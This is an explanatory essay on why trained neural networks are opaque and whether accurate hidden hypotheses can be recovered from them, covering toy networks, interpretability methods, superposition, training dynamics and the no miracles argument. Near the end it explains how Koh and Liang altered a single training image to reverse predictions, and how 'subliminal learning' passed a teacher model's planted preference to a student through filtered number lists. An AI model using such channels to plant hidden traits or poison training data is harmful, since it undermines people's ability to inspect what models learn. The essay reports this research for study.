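# The opacity of deep learning, and whether accurate hidden hypotheses can be recovered from trained networks

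## What a trained network is and what it means to call it opaque

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers build a large formula, called a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes rules for the task into the program. Neural networks now predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, forecast global weather and write fluent text. But an engineer who can see every number inside such a network usually cannot explain why it predicted one protein shape rather than another.

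Philosophers and computer scientists call this condition opacity. It makes it harder for anyone who relies on an answer to check where it came from. Scientists have a further reason to care, because a network that predicts protein shapes more accurately than earlier methods might contain a correct account of folding that nobody has yet stated. Whether trained networks contain such accounts, and whether people can extract them, is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one. Both parts require a clear understanding of what a network is.

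### A network small enough to read in full

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), explains feedforward networks using one that computes "exclusive-or". Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase lamp with a switch on each of two floors can follow the same rule, so that it is on when exactly one switch is up.

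The network first computes two intermediate numbers from the inputs x₁ and x₂, then combines them into an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

This network illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The multipliers are called weights. All four weights between the inputs and the intermediate numbers equal 1, so they do not appear in the formulas, and the two output weights are 1 and −2. The constants the network adds, here 0 and −1, are biases. Weights and biases together are the parameters; this network has nine, counting an output bias of 0, and a large language model has billions. Each place where the network computes one number is a unit, and units that work side by side form a layer. Researchers call the middle layer "hidden" because the training examples specify only the final output, not what the middle layer should compute. The "deep" in deep learning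 refers to long chains of such layers. In compact notation, the hidden layer is h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of four weights and b = (0, −1).

The operation max(0, …), which replaces any negative number with zero, is the activation function. A unit's activation is the value it produces for a particular input. Parameters stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input. Researchers might look in either for what a network has learned.

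Here is the whole computation for the four possible inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the activation function, the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, which cannot produce the required outputs. The output has to rise with x₂ when x₁ is 0 and fall with x₂ when x₁ is 1, and one fixed multiplier on x₂ cannot do both. The best weighted sum outputs 0.5 for every input.

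Every number in the network is visible. A reader given only the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 and instructions for combining them could calculate any output by hand. But she would have to work out for herself that the network computes exclusive-or, either by running the inputs and recognising the pattern, or by noticing that h₁ counts how many inputs are on, that h₂ is 1 only when both are, and that the last step uses h₂ to cancel the count. Even then, the list contains nothing about lamps. The same nine numbers work for switches, true and false sentences, or any two events that can happen or not, and people decide which of these the inputs stand for.

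Goodfellow and his co-authors chose these parameters by hand. Parameters are normally learned by training, which starts from small random values and needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. A simple choice is the average of the squared errors. Suppose that eight of the nine parameters are already right, but the second output weight, v, is −1 instead of −2. The network still gives the correct output for three of the four inputs, because h₂ is 0 for them and v has no effect. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 + v = 1, but it should be 0. The loss is therefore (2 + v)²/4 = 0.25. Its slope with respect to v is (2 + v)/2 = 0.5, which is positive, so lowering v will reduce the loss.

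Gradient descent moves each parameter a little way against its slope. If each step is half the slope, the first step takes v to −1.25 and the loss to about 0.14, the second takes v to about −1.44 and the loss to about 0.08, and further steps bring v closer to −2. In real training, gradient descent moves all the parameters at once and usually estimates their slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

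Training is not guaranteed to end at the solution above. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out that other solutions exist, that the starting values influence which one gradient descent reaches, and that in practice it would seldom arrive at whole numbers. For example, let h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and add them. This network also gets all four cases right, but by comparing the inputs in each direction rather than by counting. Both networks have zero loss, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. Their outputs differ only on inputs outside the data. For the pair (3, 0), the counting network outputs −1 and the comparing network outputs 3.

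### What philosophers mean by opacity

Much of the literature starts from a definition of opacity in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

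Whether a process is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys leaves this open because the answer depends on the kind of process, and even in a mathematical proof one reader needs a step that another would skip as trivial. If the relevant elements are the steps of arithmetic, the exclusive-or network with its nine numbers is not opaque to anyone who can add. If they include the fact that the network computes exclusive-or, it is opaque to our reader until she notices this, even though she already knows every step. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a larger version of the same problem. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of output, and it is not clear how anyone would find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

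Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts from the complaints of working scientists, who struggle, for instance, to predict what their models will output. He treats these complaints as symptoms and asks whether Humphreys-style opacity explains them. He concludes that it does in part, but that researchers also lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. The toy network suggests that this is a separate problem, because "exclusive-or" is such a description, and a reader can know every detail of the network and still lack it.

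Humphreys later turned to machine learning and in 2021 wrote of "representational opacity". A representation here is an internal state or structure of the network that stands for something in the target, which is the part of the world, or of mathematics, that the predictions are about. Ratti (2026) reconstructs the idea in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. The representations in a deep network are *implicit*, which means that people need some inference or transformation to work out what they refer to, and often nobody knows which one is needed. They are also *distributed*, which means that many units take part in representing one feature and each unit takes part in representing many, whereas most variables in an ordinary scientific model stand for one thing each, such as a mass or a concentration. Humphreys thought that some of these representations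 might concern aspects of reality that human beings are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret at all.

How much harm opacity does depends on what people want from the network. Ratti argues, using a case from cancer research, that it damages explanation but leaves classification largely unaffected. A biologist looking for a mechanism needs to know which entities do what to which others, and a model with very many interacting features will not translate into that sort of account. Sorting tumours into molecular classes doesn't require this translation, and biologists can check the classes against clinical and laboratory measures. This seems fair, but recovering a hypothesis from a network is an explanatory aim, so opacity is still a problem for it.

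Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object to treating opacity as a built-in property of complicated systems. They note that scientists who model human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than systems of explicit rules, because the networks show how something built roughly like a brain could do the task. And a molecular biologist who asks how mutations cause a disease may find a simple decision tree, which is a chain of if-then rules, just as opaque as a deep network, because neither helps explain the mechanism. They call this link opacity, meaning that the system conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon it models. They distinguish it from access opacity, which is difficulty in understanding how the system itself works, and a person could overcome either one and still face the other.

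The causes of opacity also vary. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three of them in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and states keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read code, and machine learning algorithms are hard to understand because of their character and the scale at which they must run to be useful. Publishing the algorithms would end the secrecy, and training would let more people read the code, but the third cause remains even for an expert who has the complete network on her own computer.

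The philosopher Kathleen Creel instead sorts opacity by level, in a 2020 taxonomy which Facchini and Termine summarise. Functional opacity is ignorance of the algorithm, as when someone has the nine numbers but doesn't realise that they compute exclusive-or. Structural opacity is ignorance of how the code carries out the algorithm, as when someone knows that the network computes exclusive-or but not how the software library multiplies W by x. Run opacity is ignorance of what happened on a physical machine in a particular run, as when someone understands the algorithm and the code but doesn't know that a faulty chip spoiled the results. The hope of finding unknown science in a network concerns functional opacity to experts with full access.

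### Inference opacity and learning opacity

At that level, two things can be obscure. A network has *inference opacity* if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it does. It has *learning opacity* (some philosophers write "training opacity") if experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general training on the data produced its parameters. The words "in general" matter because anyone with enough patience can trace the arithmetic for one input, but that trace does not explain what the network does in general.

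It is possible to understand how a network produces its outputs without understanding why training produced that network. Suppose that gradient descent, from some random start, had arrived at the counting network. Our reader understands that network completely and can explain any of its outputs. But to explain why training ended there and not at the comparing network, she would have to reconstruct the path from the starting values, and inspecting the nine final numbers would not help her. Conversely, in some simple statistical classifiers every parameter is a frequency that anyone could count in the data, so its origin is clear, but with a million such frequencies nobody could say why the classifier gave a particular answer. Deep networks tend to be opaque in both ways because of their size and the way training proceeds.

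Philosophers of science also distinguish how-opacity from what-opacity, a distinction similar but not identical to the one between learning opacity and inference opacity. How-opacity concerns how training changes the network's function in response to data, so it is close to learning opacity. What-opacity concerns what was learned, meaning which regularity in the data the network's success depends on. This differs from inference opacity, which concerns the route the network takes from input to output. Researchers can sometimes identify the regularity without examining the network's internals.

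In *What Is the Machine Learning?* (2018), Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek used simulated particle collisions in which a network had to distinguish traces of a hypothetical new particle from the background. They flattened the distribution of one physical quantity at a time, which removed the information it carried, and measured how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell the two apart once the information about mass was removed. Another version also affected the angles of the outgoing particles, and there the network kept some of its ability until the physicists also removed a measure of those angles. They learned what the network relied on without examining its weights or activations. However, they had to know which quantities to try, so the method could not have identified an important quantity that no one had yet defined.

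The two pairs of terms also differ in scope. Those who introduced what-opacity hold that it is unique to deep learning, while inference opacity is a common complaint about other large statistical models too. If both claims are right, what-opacity and inference opacity are different notions. Inference opacity and learning opacity are more convenient terms for studying the inside of a network, but they leave open the question of what the network learned, which is the question about how it relates to the world.

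### Four questions and the tools for answering them

If a network's predictive success indicates that it contains accurate hypotheses about its target, there is a practical reason to look for a way to reach them, or at least to understand them in part. Such a *hidden hypothesis* would be an accurate representation of how the target works that the network uses, but that nobody wrote into it or has yet stated. The inference from success to accuracy rests on the no miracles argument, the claim that the best explanation of predictive success is the accuracy of whatever produced the predictions. Defenders of the argument disagree about how much to claim. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), for example, argues only for "quasi-representations", things that would be representations if they were also about something.

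The claim that researchers have recovered a hidden hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Four questions help separate these claims. They are a convenient way to sort the evidence, not a standard scheme from the literature.

- Is the hypothesis present in the network?
- Does the network use it in producing its outputs?
- Is it accurate about the target?
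- Can people grasp it?

The answers can differ. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂), to the counting network and give it an output weight of 0. This unit is 1 exactly when only the first switch is up, so the information is present, but the network doesn't use the unit to compute its output. Or suppose the staircase lamp has a timer and goes out after ten minutes. The network still computes exclusive-or perfectly, and anyone can understand that it does, but exclusive-or is the wrong account of the lamp.

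A network may also rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but isn't part of what the task is meant to be about. Ratti mentions networks that might classify medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information included in the image by mistake. Such a network does use this feature, and people may understand it at once, but the feature is not a discovery about cancer. Establishing whether a hypothesis is accurate requires evidence from outside the network.

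There are tools for studying presence, use and graspability. Several belong to *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs internally.

A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A probe for "both switches are up" would easily succeed on the exclusive-or network, because h₂ is that quantity. Success is evidence that the quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could read "only the first switch is up" just as easily from the idle third unit.

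In an *intervention*, researchers test whether the network uses an activation by changing it and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. If h₂ cancels the count when both inputs are on, forcing it to 0 for the input (1, 1) should change the output from 0 to 2, and it does. Forcing the idle unit to any value does not change the output.

In large networks, single units rarely correspond this neatly to quantities we can name. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. The name is a conjecture that they need to test further, above all with interventions.

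*Symbolic regression* is an automated search for a short formula that reproduces given numbers. From the inputs and outputs in the table above, it might return x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is correct in all four rows and easy to understand. But the counting network never multiplies one input by the other, and for inputs 3 and 0 it outputs −1, while the formula gives 3. A formula that fits a network's outputs may therefore describe the data, or even the target, well even though the network computes its answers differently.

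## Why inference and learning are hard to follow

The exclusive-or network has most of the properties that people blame for the opacity of deep learning. It works with continuous numbers, it is nonlinear (its output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs), nobody assigned meanings to its hidden units in advance, and gradient descent could have found its parameters in many small steps. Yet a patient reader can understand it completely, and the obvious difference between it and the networks people find opaque is its small size.

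A test from the philosophy of machine learning can check whether size, or any other property, is enough to make a model opaque. We take a small model that everyone finds transparent, add the property, and check whether the result is opaque. If it is, the property is *sufficient* for opacity, though there may be other causes too. Removing one property at a time from a deep network would not work if opacity has several causes, because the remaining causes could keep the network opaque.

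### Adding one property at a time

Decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers make good starting points. A decision tree for the staircase lamp could run: if the first switch is up, the lamp is on only when the second is down; if the first is down, the lamp is on only when the second is up. A Naive Bayes classifier for film reviews stores how often each word occurs in favourable and in unfavourable reviews, and multiplies these frequencies to judge a new review. When either model is small, a person can follow every prediction and recompute every parameter from the data. The test gives these results:

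| Property added | What it means | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for learning opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | quantities that vary smoothly | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | output is not a weighted sum of inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | internal quantities have no assigned meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | training adjusts parameters batch by batch | no | yes, if the order of the data affects the result |

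Even in these models, size makes predictions hard to follow. If a short review contains four favourable words and two unfavourable ones, it is fair to explain the prediction by saying that the four outweigh the two. If thousands of words each affect the prediction slightly, nobody can keep them all in mind, even by going through the frequencies one by one. A tree with a million nested conditions is just as hard to follow. However many frequencies there are, though, it is still clear where each one came from.

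Continuity does not make a small model hard to follow. A tree that checks whether someone is over 15 and over six feet tall uses continuous quantities and is easy to understand. The lamp tree is also easy to understand, even though it computes exclusive-or, a nonlinear function that no weighted sum can compute. Activation functions are simple too. The one in the exclusive-or network works like an income tax with a tax-free allowance. Its output is zero below a threshold and rises in proportion to the input above it.

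Chains of such rules take more effort to follow. Suppose one rule turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone, and the next turns the result r into 4r + 3 if r is above 15 and otherwise leaves it alone. Numbers up to 15 stay as they are, numbers above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and numbers above 30 become 12x + 19. No one could follow a hundred rules in a row, but the difficulty would again come from size, in this case the number of rules.

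Hidden units and weights have no meaning assigned to them in advance, a property called "instrumentality" that some philosophers treat as central. In the equation for a damped spring, the symbols stand for things such as friction and the frequency of the swing, and scientists who use the equation for the concentration of a chemical give the symbols new meanings. On this view, a trained network differs because only its inputs and outputs have an interpretation, and the weights between them have none, whatever the inputs stand for.

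The reply is that scientists routinely combine variables. Mass is density times volume, and using "mass" at a branch of a tree doesn't make the tree harder to read. The exclusive-or network supports this reply, because our reader found a meaning for h₂ even though nobody had assigned it one.

Learning that proceeds one example at a time can be hard to follow because the result may depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which starts at 1 and moves halfway towards each training example in turn. If the examples are 2 and then 0, the parameter goes to 1.5 and ends at 0.75. In the reverse order, it goes to 0.5 and ends at 1.25. Someone who has the final value but no record of the order cannot say how the data produced it, even though the model has only one parameter. Averaging the two examples avoids this problem, since it gives 1 in either order. Some incremental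 methods avoid it too, such as procedures for growing decision trees that guarantee the same tree whatever the order.

None of this affects inference opacity. The random starting values of an untrained network could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, exactly match the final values of a trained one, and the two networks would be equally hard to follow.

### Which objections survive

Deep networks have many of these properties at once, and testing them one at a time may miss their combined effect. Defenders of the test answer that nobody has produced a small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. They add that other large, incrementally trained models without assigned meanings count as transparent, such as online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on an answer and change as new data arrive. This example seems to conflict with their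 own result, since a large forest should be opaque if size is sufficient.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives nonlinearity a bigger role. He calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it. A large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, because only practical limits such as working memory prevent a person from contemplating it all at once. He argues that deep networks are neither, partly because nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. The lamp tree shows that this can't be a general rule about nonlinearity, and Zerilli himself classifies random forests as intelligible even though they are nonlinear.

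His point about interactions still holds, though. In a linear model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, each input has one weight, which gives its contribution whatever the other inputs are. If the inputs can interact freely, the contribution of one may depend on all the rest, and there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations to consider. The test shows that nonlinearity alone does not make a small model opaque, but it doesn't measure how much nonlinearity adds to the opacity of a large one, which seems to be a great deal. We could call this "size" too, but then the word would no longer mean the number of parameters.

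Complexity would have to mean something like the length of the shortest adequate description. A multiplication table with a million entries is as big as a tree with a million branches, but anyone who recognizes the table for what it is can explain every entry. So Beisbart's point about missing higher-level descriptions seems more important than the number of parameters. Nobody can follow a large network without such a description, and researchers rarely have one.

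Nothing guarantees that a good short description exists. Engineers can sometimes delete 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that had a million parameters still has 50,000. Going further usually means accepting a less faithful account. We can write the trade-off as a search for a simpler model g that stands in for the network f and minimises

D(f, g) + λ · size(g)

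where D measures how much the two disagree and λ sets how much disagreement we will accept for the sake of brevity. Someone who wants a long novel summarised in half a page has chosen a high λ and will lose most of the plot. For the multiplication table, brevity costs nothing. Only experiments can show which of these a given scientific network resembles.

### More features than units

Short descriptions are hard to find partly because single units are often the wrong things to describe. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how a layer can store more features than it has units, which they called superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

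Take a layer with two units and no activation function of its own, so that its activations are a point in a plane. Three features can share the plane if each has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Then max(0, …) turns both false readings into 0, leaving the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are both 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their activations cancel out and every reading is 0.

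The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, often arranging them in regular shapes such as this triangle.

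The two units are hard to interpret separately. The first has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it responds to all three features but cannot distinguish B from C. The second has an activation of 0 for A and opposite values for B and C. Neither unit corresponds to a feature, even though the layer as a whole stores all three in an orderly way. Our reader could interpret h₂ more easily because its meaning happened to be contained in one unit. The reply about compound variables like mass is right in principle, but in a layer with superposition, researchers have to find the variables first.

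In a larger layer with 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the triangle, so a great many features can overlap slightly without much harm. This is why researchers look for meaningful directions and train sparse autoencoders to propose them.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in the open language models they examined. They argue that superposition helps explain why larger models perform better, because features in a wider layer overlap less and the resulting errors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the width. If so, interference is normal in these models rather than an occasional side effect of storing rare features.

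In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A list of separate directions would split this curve into pieces, so finding directions may be only part of understanding a network.

### Learning as a complex system

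A complete description of a network's features would not explain why training produced them. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that missing records do not fully account for this problem. They use "learning opacity" to mean any lack of understanding of how weights change during training, including how fast the loss falls and what kind of solution training reaches.

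They compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. The weights are the state of the system, gradient descent is the rule by which the state changes, and the training data are the environment. Seen this way, training has some of the features that make natural systems hard to understand.

One reason is that a small change in the starting point can lead to a very different result. A standard example from population biology is a rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Ten steps from 0.51 lead to about 0.53, while ten steps from 0.52 lead to about 0.996. For networks, Stein and Raidl point to the methods engineers use to draw the random starting weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010) compared two methods that used uniform distributions with different parameters, and for one activation function the test errors differed by up to 12%. Kaiming He and colleagues (2015)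 changed one parameter of a bell-shaped distribution, and on one task this determined whether training worked at all.

These effects are large, but the comparison with the population rule is loose, because a new recipe can rescale all the weights in a network, whereas the population rule has a single number changing in its second decimal place. Stein and Raidl concede that the argument depends on what counts as a small change.

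Feedback is easy to see in a network with two weights in a row, a and b, whose output for the input 1 is ab. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is the squared error, (ab − 1)². Its slope is 2(ab − 1)b with respect to a, and 2(ab − 1)a with respect to b. So how fast each weight changes depends on the other weight, and each change alters the next slope for both. In a deep network, millions of weights affect each other this way.

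Stein and Raidl think this may be why researchers struggle to find a manageable formula for the weights of realistic networks. Researchers instead generalise from experiments, which brings the usual risks of statistical work, such as experiments that favour the result their designers hope to show. They have one advantage over meteorologists, because the program they run is itself the system they want to understand, while meteorologists must work with an imperfect model of the atmosphere.

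A network must be sensitive to its data to learn from it, but people cannot foresee the effects of that sensitivity. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017) in which a change to one training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The change was too slight to see, so someone looking through the training set would not have found it. Koh and Liang designed the change to do damage, so the result is a worst case and only weak evidence about the effect of a typical image.

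A doctor can justify a diagnosis by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Researchers try to explain a network's output in a similar way, by attributing it to particular training examples. These attributions are often unreliable, because the effect of an example depends on the state of the network when the example arrives. If the network already predicts the example correctly, the weights hardly change. So even if two networks receive the same data in the same order, their answers can depend on different examples because their starting weights were different. A complete record of training would remove the uncertainty about one network, but a million updates to a billion weights would leave 10¹⁵ separate changes to follow.

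Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because networks would no longer learn in the same way without feedback or sensitivity to data. This is plausible for the exact path of each weight, but it doesn't follow for coarser facts about training. They illustrate feedback with a classic model of predators and prey, in which fairly simple equations describe the two populations even though nobody can derive the fate of each animal. They themselves suggest that finding the right level of coarse description is a promising route.

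### Random labels and a liking for owls

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, poses a problem for any such description. They trained standard image networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, after replacing the labels with random ones. One network with about 1.6 million parameters still matched every training label, but it scored about 10% on new pictures, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network also matched every training label and scored about 86% on new pictures.

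So the network is big enough to memorise the whole training set, and gradient descent can find weights that do this. Traditional explanations of why a model works on new cases relied on limits to what it could fit, which cannot explain the 86%. The explanation must also involve the structure of real data and which of the many solutions that fit the training set perfectly gradient descent tends to reach. The experiment also shows that success on the training examples is no evidence of a hidden hypothesis, because a network can achieve it even when there is nothing to discover.

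In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pick up another model's preference from training data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no comparable shift. The effect generally failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any model could pick up.

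Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for a simplified case. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training shifts its weights by a small amount δ. For small shifts, the outputs change in proportion, by Jδ, where J is a table of slopes that records how each output responds to each weight. Now train the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, using squared error as the loss. One gradient step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To compare this direction with the teacher's shift, multiply the two weight by weight and add up the results:

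δ · (JᵀJδ) = (Jδ) · (Jδ) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. The proof covers a single small step, whereas the real training took many. But it helps explain why people could not have found the trait by reading the data, since what a model learns from the numbers depends on the weights it already has.

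### What theory already explains

The argument about teachers and students works because small changes to a network's weights change its outputs nearly in proportion. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the same simplification as a main tool in the research programme they describe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They see complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle, because researchers can measure every weight, slope and training example. They expect a "mechanics" of learning that predicts overall quantities without following each part, much as physicists derive the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

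Engineers still find many settings by trial and error, but they can use some of this theory to choose the size of the starting weights. If a unit adds up n inputs of similar size, each multiplied by a random weight, the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of n. Weights of about 1/√n keep the sum roughly the same size whatever n is, so a unit with 10,000 inputs needs starting weights of around 0.01.

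Simon and colleagues also point to networks whose training researchers can solve exactly. The chain of two weights is the smallest *deep linear network*, which is a network with several layers but no activation functions. Let a and b start equal, call their product p, and let the correct output be s. If the steps are very small, p grows at the rate

4p(s − p)

which is also the equation for a population that grows quickly and then levels off. From p = 0.01, it takes about 1.15 units of time to get halfway to s = 1, but only 0.66 to get halfway to s = 2. Larger networks of this type likewise learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones. Ordinary nonlinear networks show a similar tendency and often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

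The same chain illustrates the difference between "lazy" training, in which the weights barely change, and "rich" training, in which they change substantially. Researchers discovered this distinction by studying extremely wide networks. Let the correct output be 1 again. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, b only has to reach about 0.1 and a hardly moves, so training is lazy. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0, both have to end up near 1, so training is rich. Researchers understand lazy training well, and can even predict a network's average error on new data from its slopes at the start and the structure of the data. However, a lazy network's hidden activations barely change either, so it does not form the new features that anyone looking for a hidden hypothesis hopes to find. Researchers have solved special cases of rich training, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework covers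 them.

Simon and colleagues also see progress in some simple empirical laws, such as those that relate a model's performance to its scale, and in methods for tuning settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that mathematics and code specify a network completely, but is less impressed by such regularities. He points out that the known ones typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same gravity acts on the Earth's surface and keeps the Moon in orbit. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

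They are confident that a future theory will describe coarse quantities, but they regard a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems as all but hopeless. The theory they expect might let engineers predict how quickly a protein network will learn, how accurate it will become and what kinds of feature will form first. Someone would still have to look inside the network to find out what it has learned about folding.

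## The argument from predictive success to accurate hidden representations

Looking inside a trained network takes a great deal of work, which is wasted if the network contains no accurate representations. The no miracles argument gives a reason to expect such representations before anyone has looked. Philosophers developed the argument for scientific theories, and the version for networks has the same difficulties.

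### Successful theories and the base-rate problem

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the argument famous in 1975. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to predict an eclipse decades ahead, and science has many successes like this. If the theories behind them were badly wrong, so much success would look like a miracle. Scientific realists conclude that successful theories are at least approximately true.

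We can state the argument with probabilities. Let T be the claim that a theory is approximately true, and S the claim that it is empirically successful. P(S | T) is the probability of S given T.

- P(S | T) is high.
- P(S | not T) is low.
- Therefore, P(T | S) is high.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 theories are approximately true, and that 90% of those succeed but only 10% of the others do. Then 9 true theories succeed, along with 99 false ones. Both premises hold, but a successful theory has only about an 8% chance of being true. Magnus and Callender raised this objection in 2004, and Howson raised it again in 2013. A doctor makes the same mistake by trusting a positive test without considering how rare the disease is. The argument needs a further premise, that true theories are not too rare among the candidates, and an opponent of realism has no reason to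 grant it.

Dawid and Hartmann (2018) showed how to do without that premise. They consider a whole domain of theories and use something scientists can observe, the proportion r of theories in it that succeed. Every success comes from a theory that is either approximately true or not. If p is the proportion of theories that are approximately true, then

r = P(S | T) · p + P(S | not T) · (1 − p)

and therefore

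p = (r − P(S | not T)) / (P(S | T) − P(S | not T))

In one example from the literature, true theories succeed at a rate of 0.9, false theories at 0.1, and theories overall at 0.3. The proportion of true theories, p, is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of these succeed, while 75 of the 750 false ones succeed. So 225 of the 300 successful theories are true, and P(T | S) is 0.75, even though most theories in the domain fail.

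The result is very sensitive to the success rate of false theories, which is the only input varied in the table. The row for 0.1 comes from the published example, and the other rows are calculated with the same formulas.

| Success rate of false theories | Proportion of true theories, p | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
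| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If false theories succeed 25% of the time, they account for about 77% of the observed successes, and only about 8% of the theories in the domain are true. A successful theory is more likely to be false than true whenever false theories succeed more than 18% of the time. A realist therefore needs to specify how low that rate is, because calling it "low" doesn't show that a successful theory is probably true.

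The overall success rate matters too. If 80% of the theories in the domain succeeded, and false ones succeeded at a rate of 0.25, the final figure would still be about 0.95. The choice of domain is therefore important, especially for neural networks. Researchers mostly publish networks that work, and counting every abandoned training run could lower the overall rate considerably. Nobody can directly count how often inaccurate networks succeed, because that would require knowing which ones are inaccurate.

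### From theories to networks

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) recounts how Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel applied the argument to AI in 2024. They claimed that anyone who accepts the frequency version for theories should also accept it for AI systems that make many successful new predictions. To defend this claim, they had to address three differences between a theory and a network.

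A theory consists of statements that can be true or false, but a network consists of numbers, so the argument replaces approximate truth with accuracy. A map can correctly show that the Nile is 4,100 miles long, and one map can be more accurate than another, though a map as a whole is neither true nor false. Many philosophers already think of theories as collections of models instead of sentences, so they also need a notion like accuracy.

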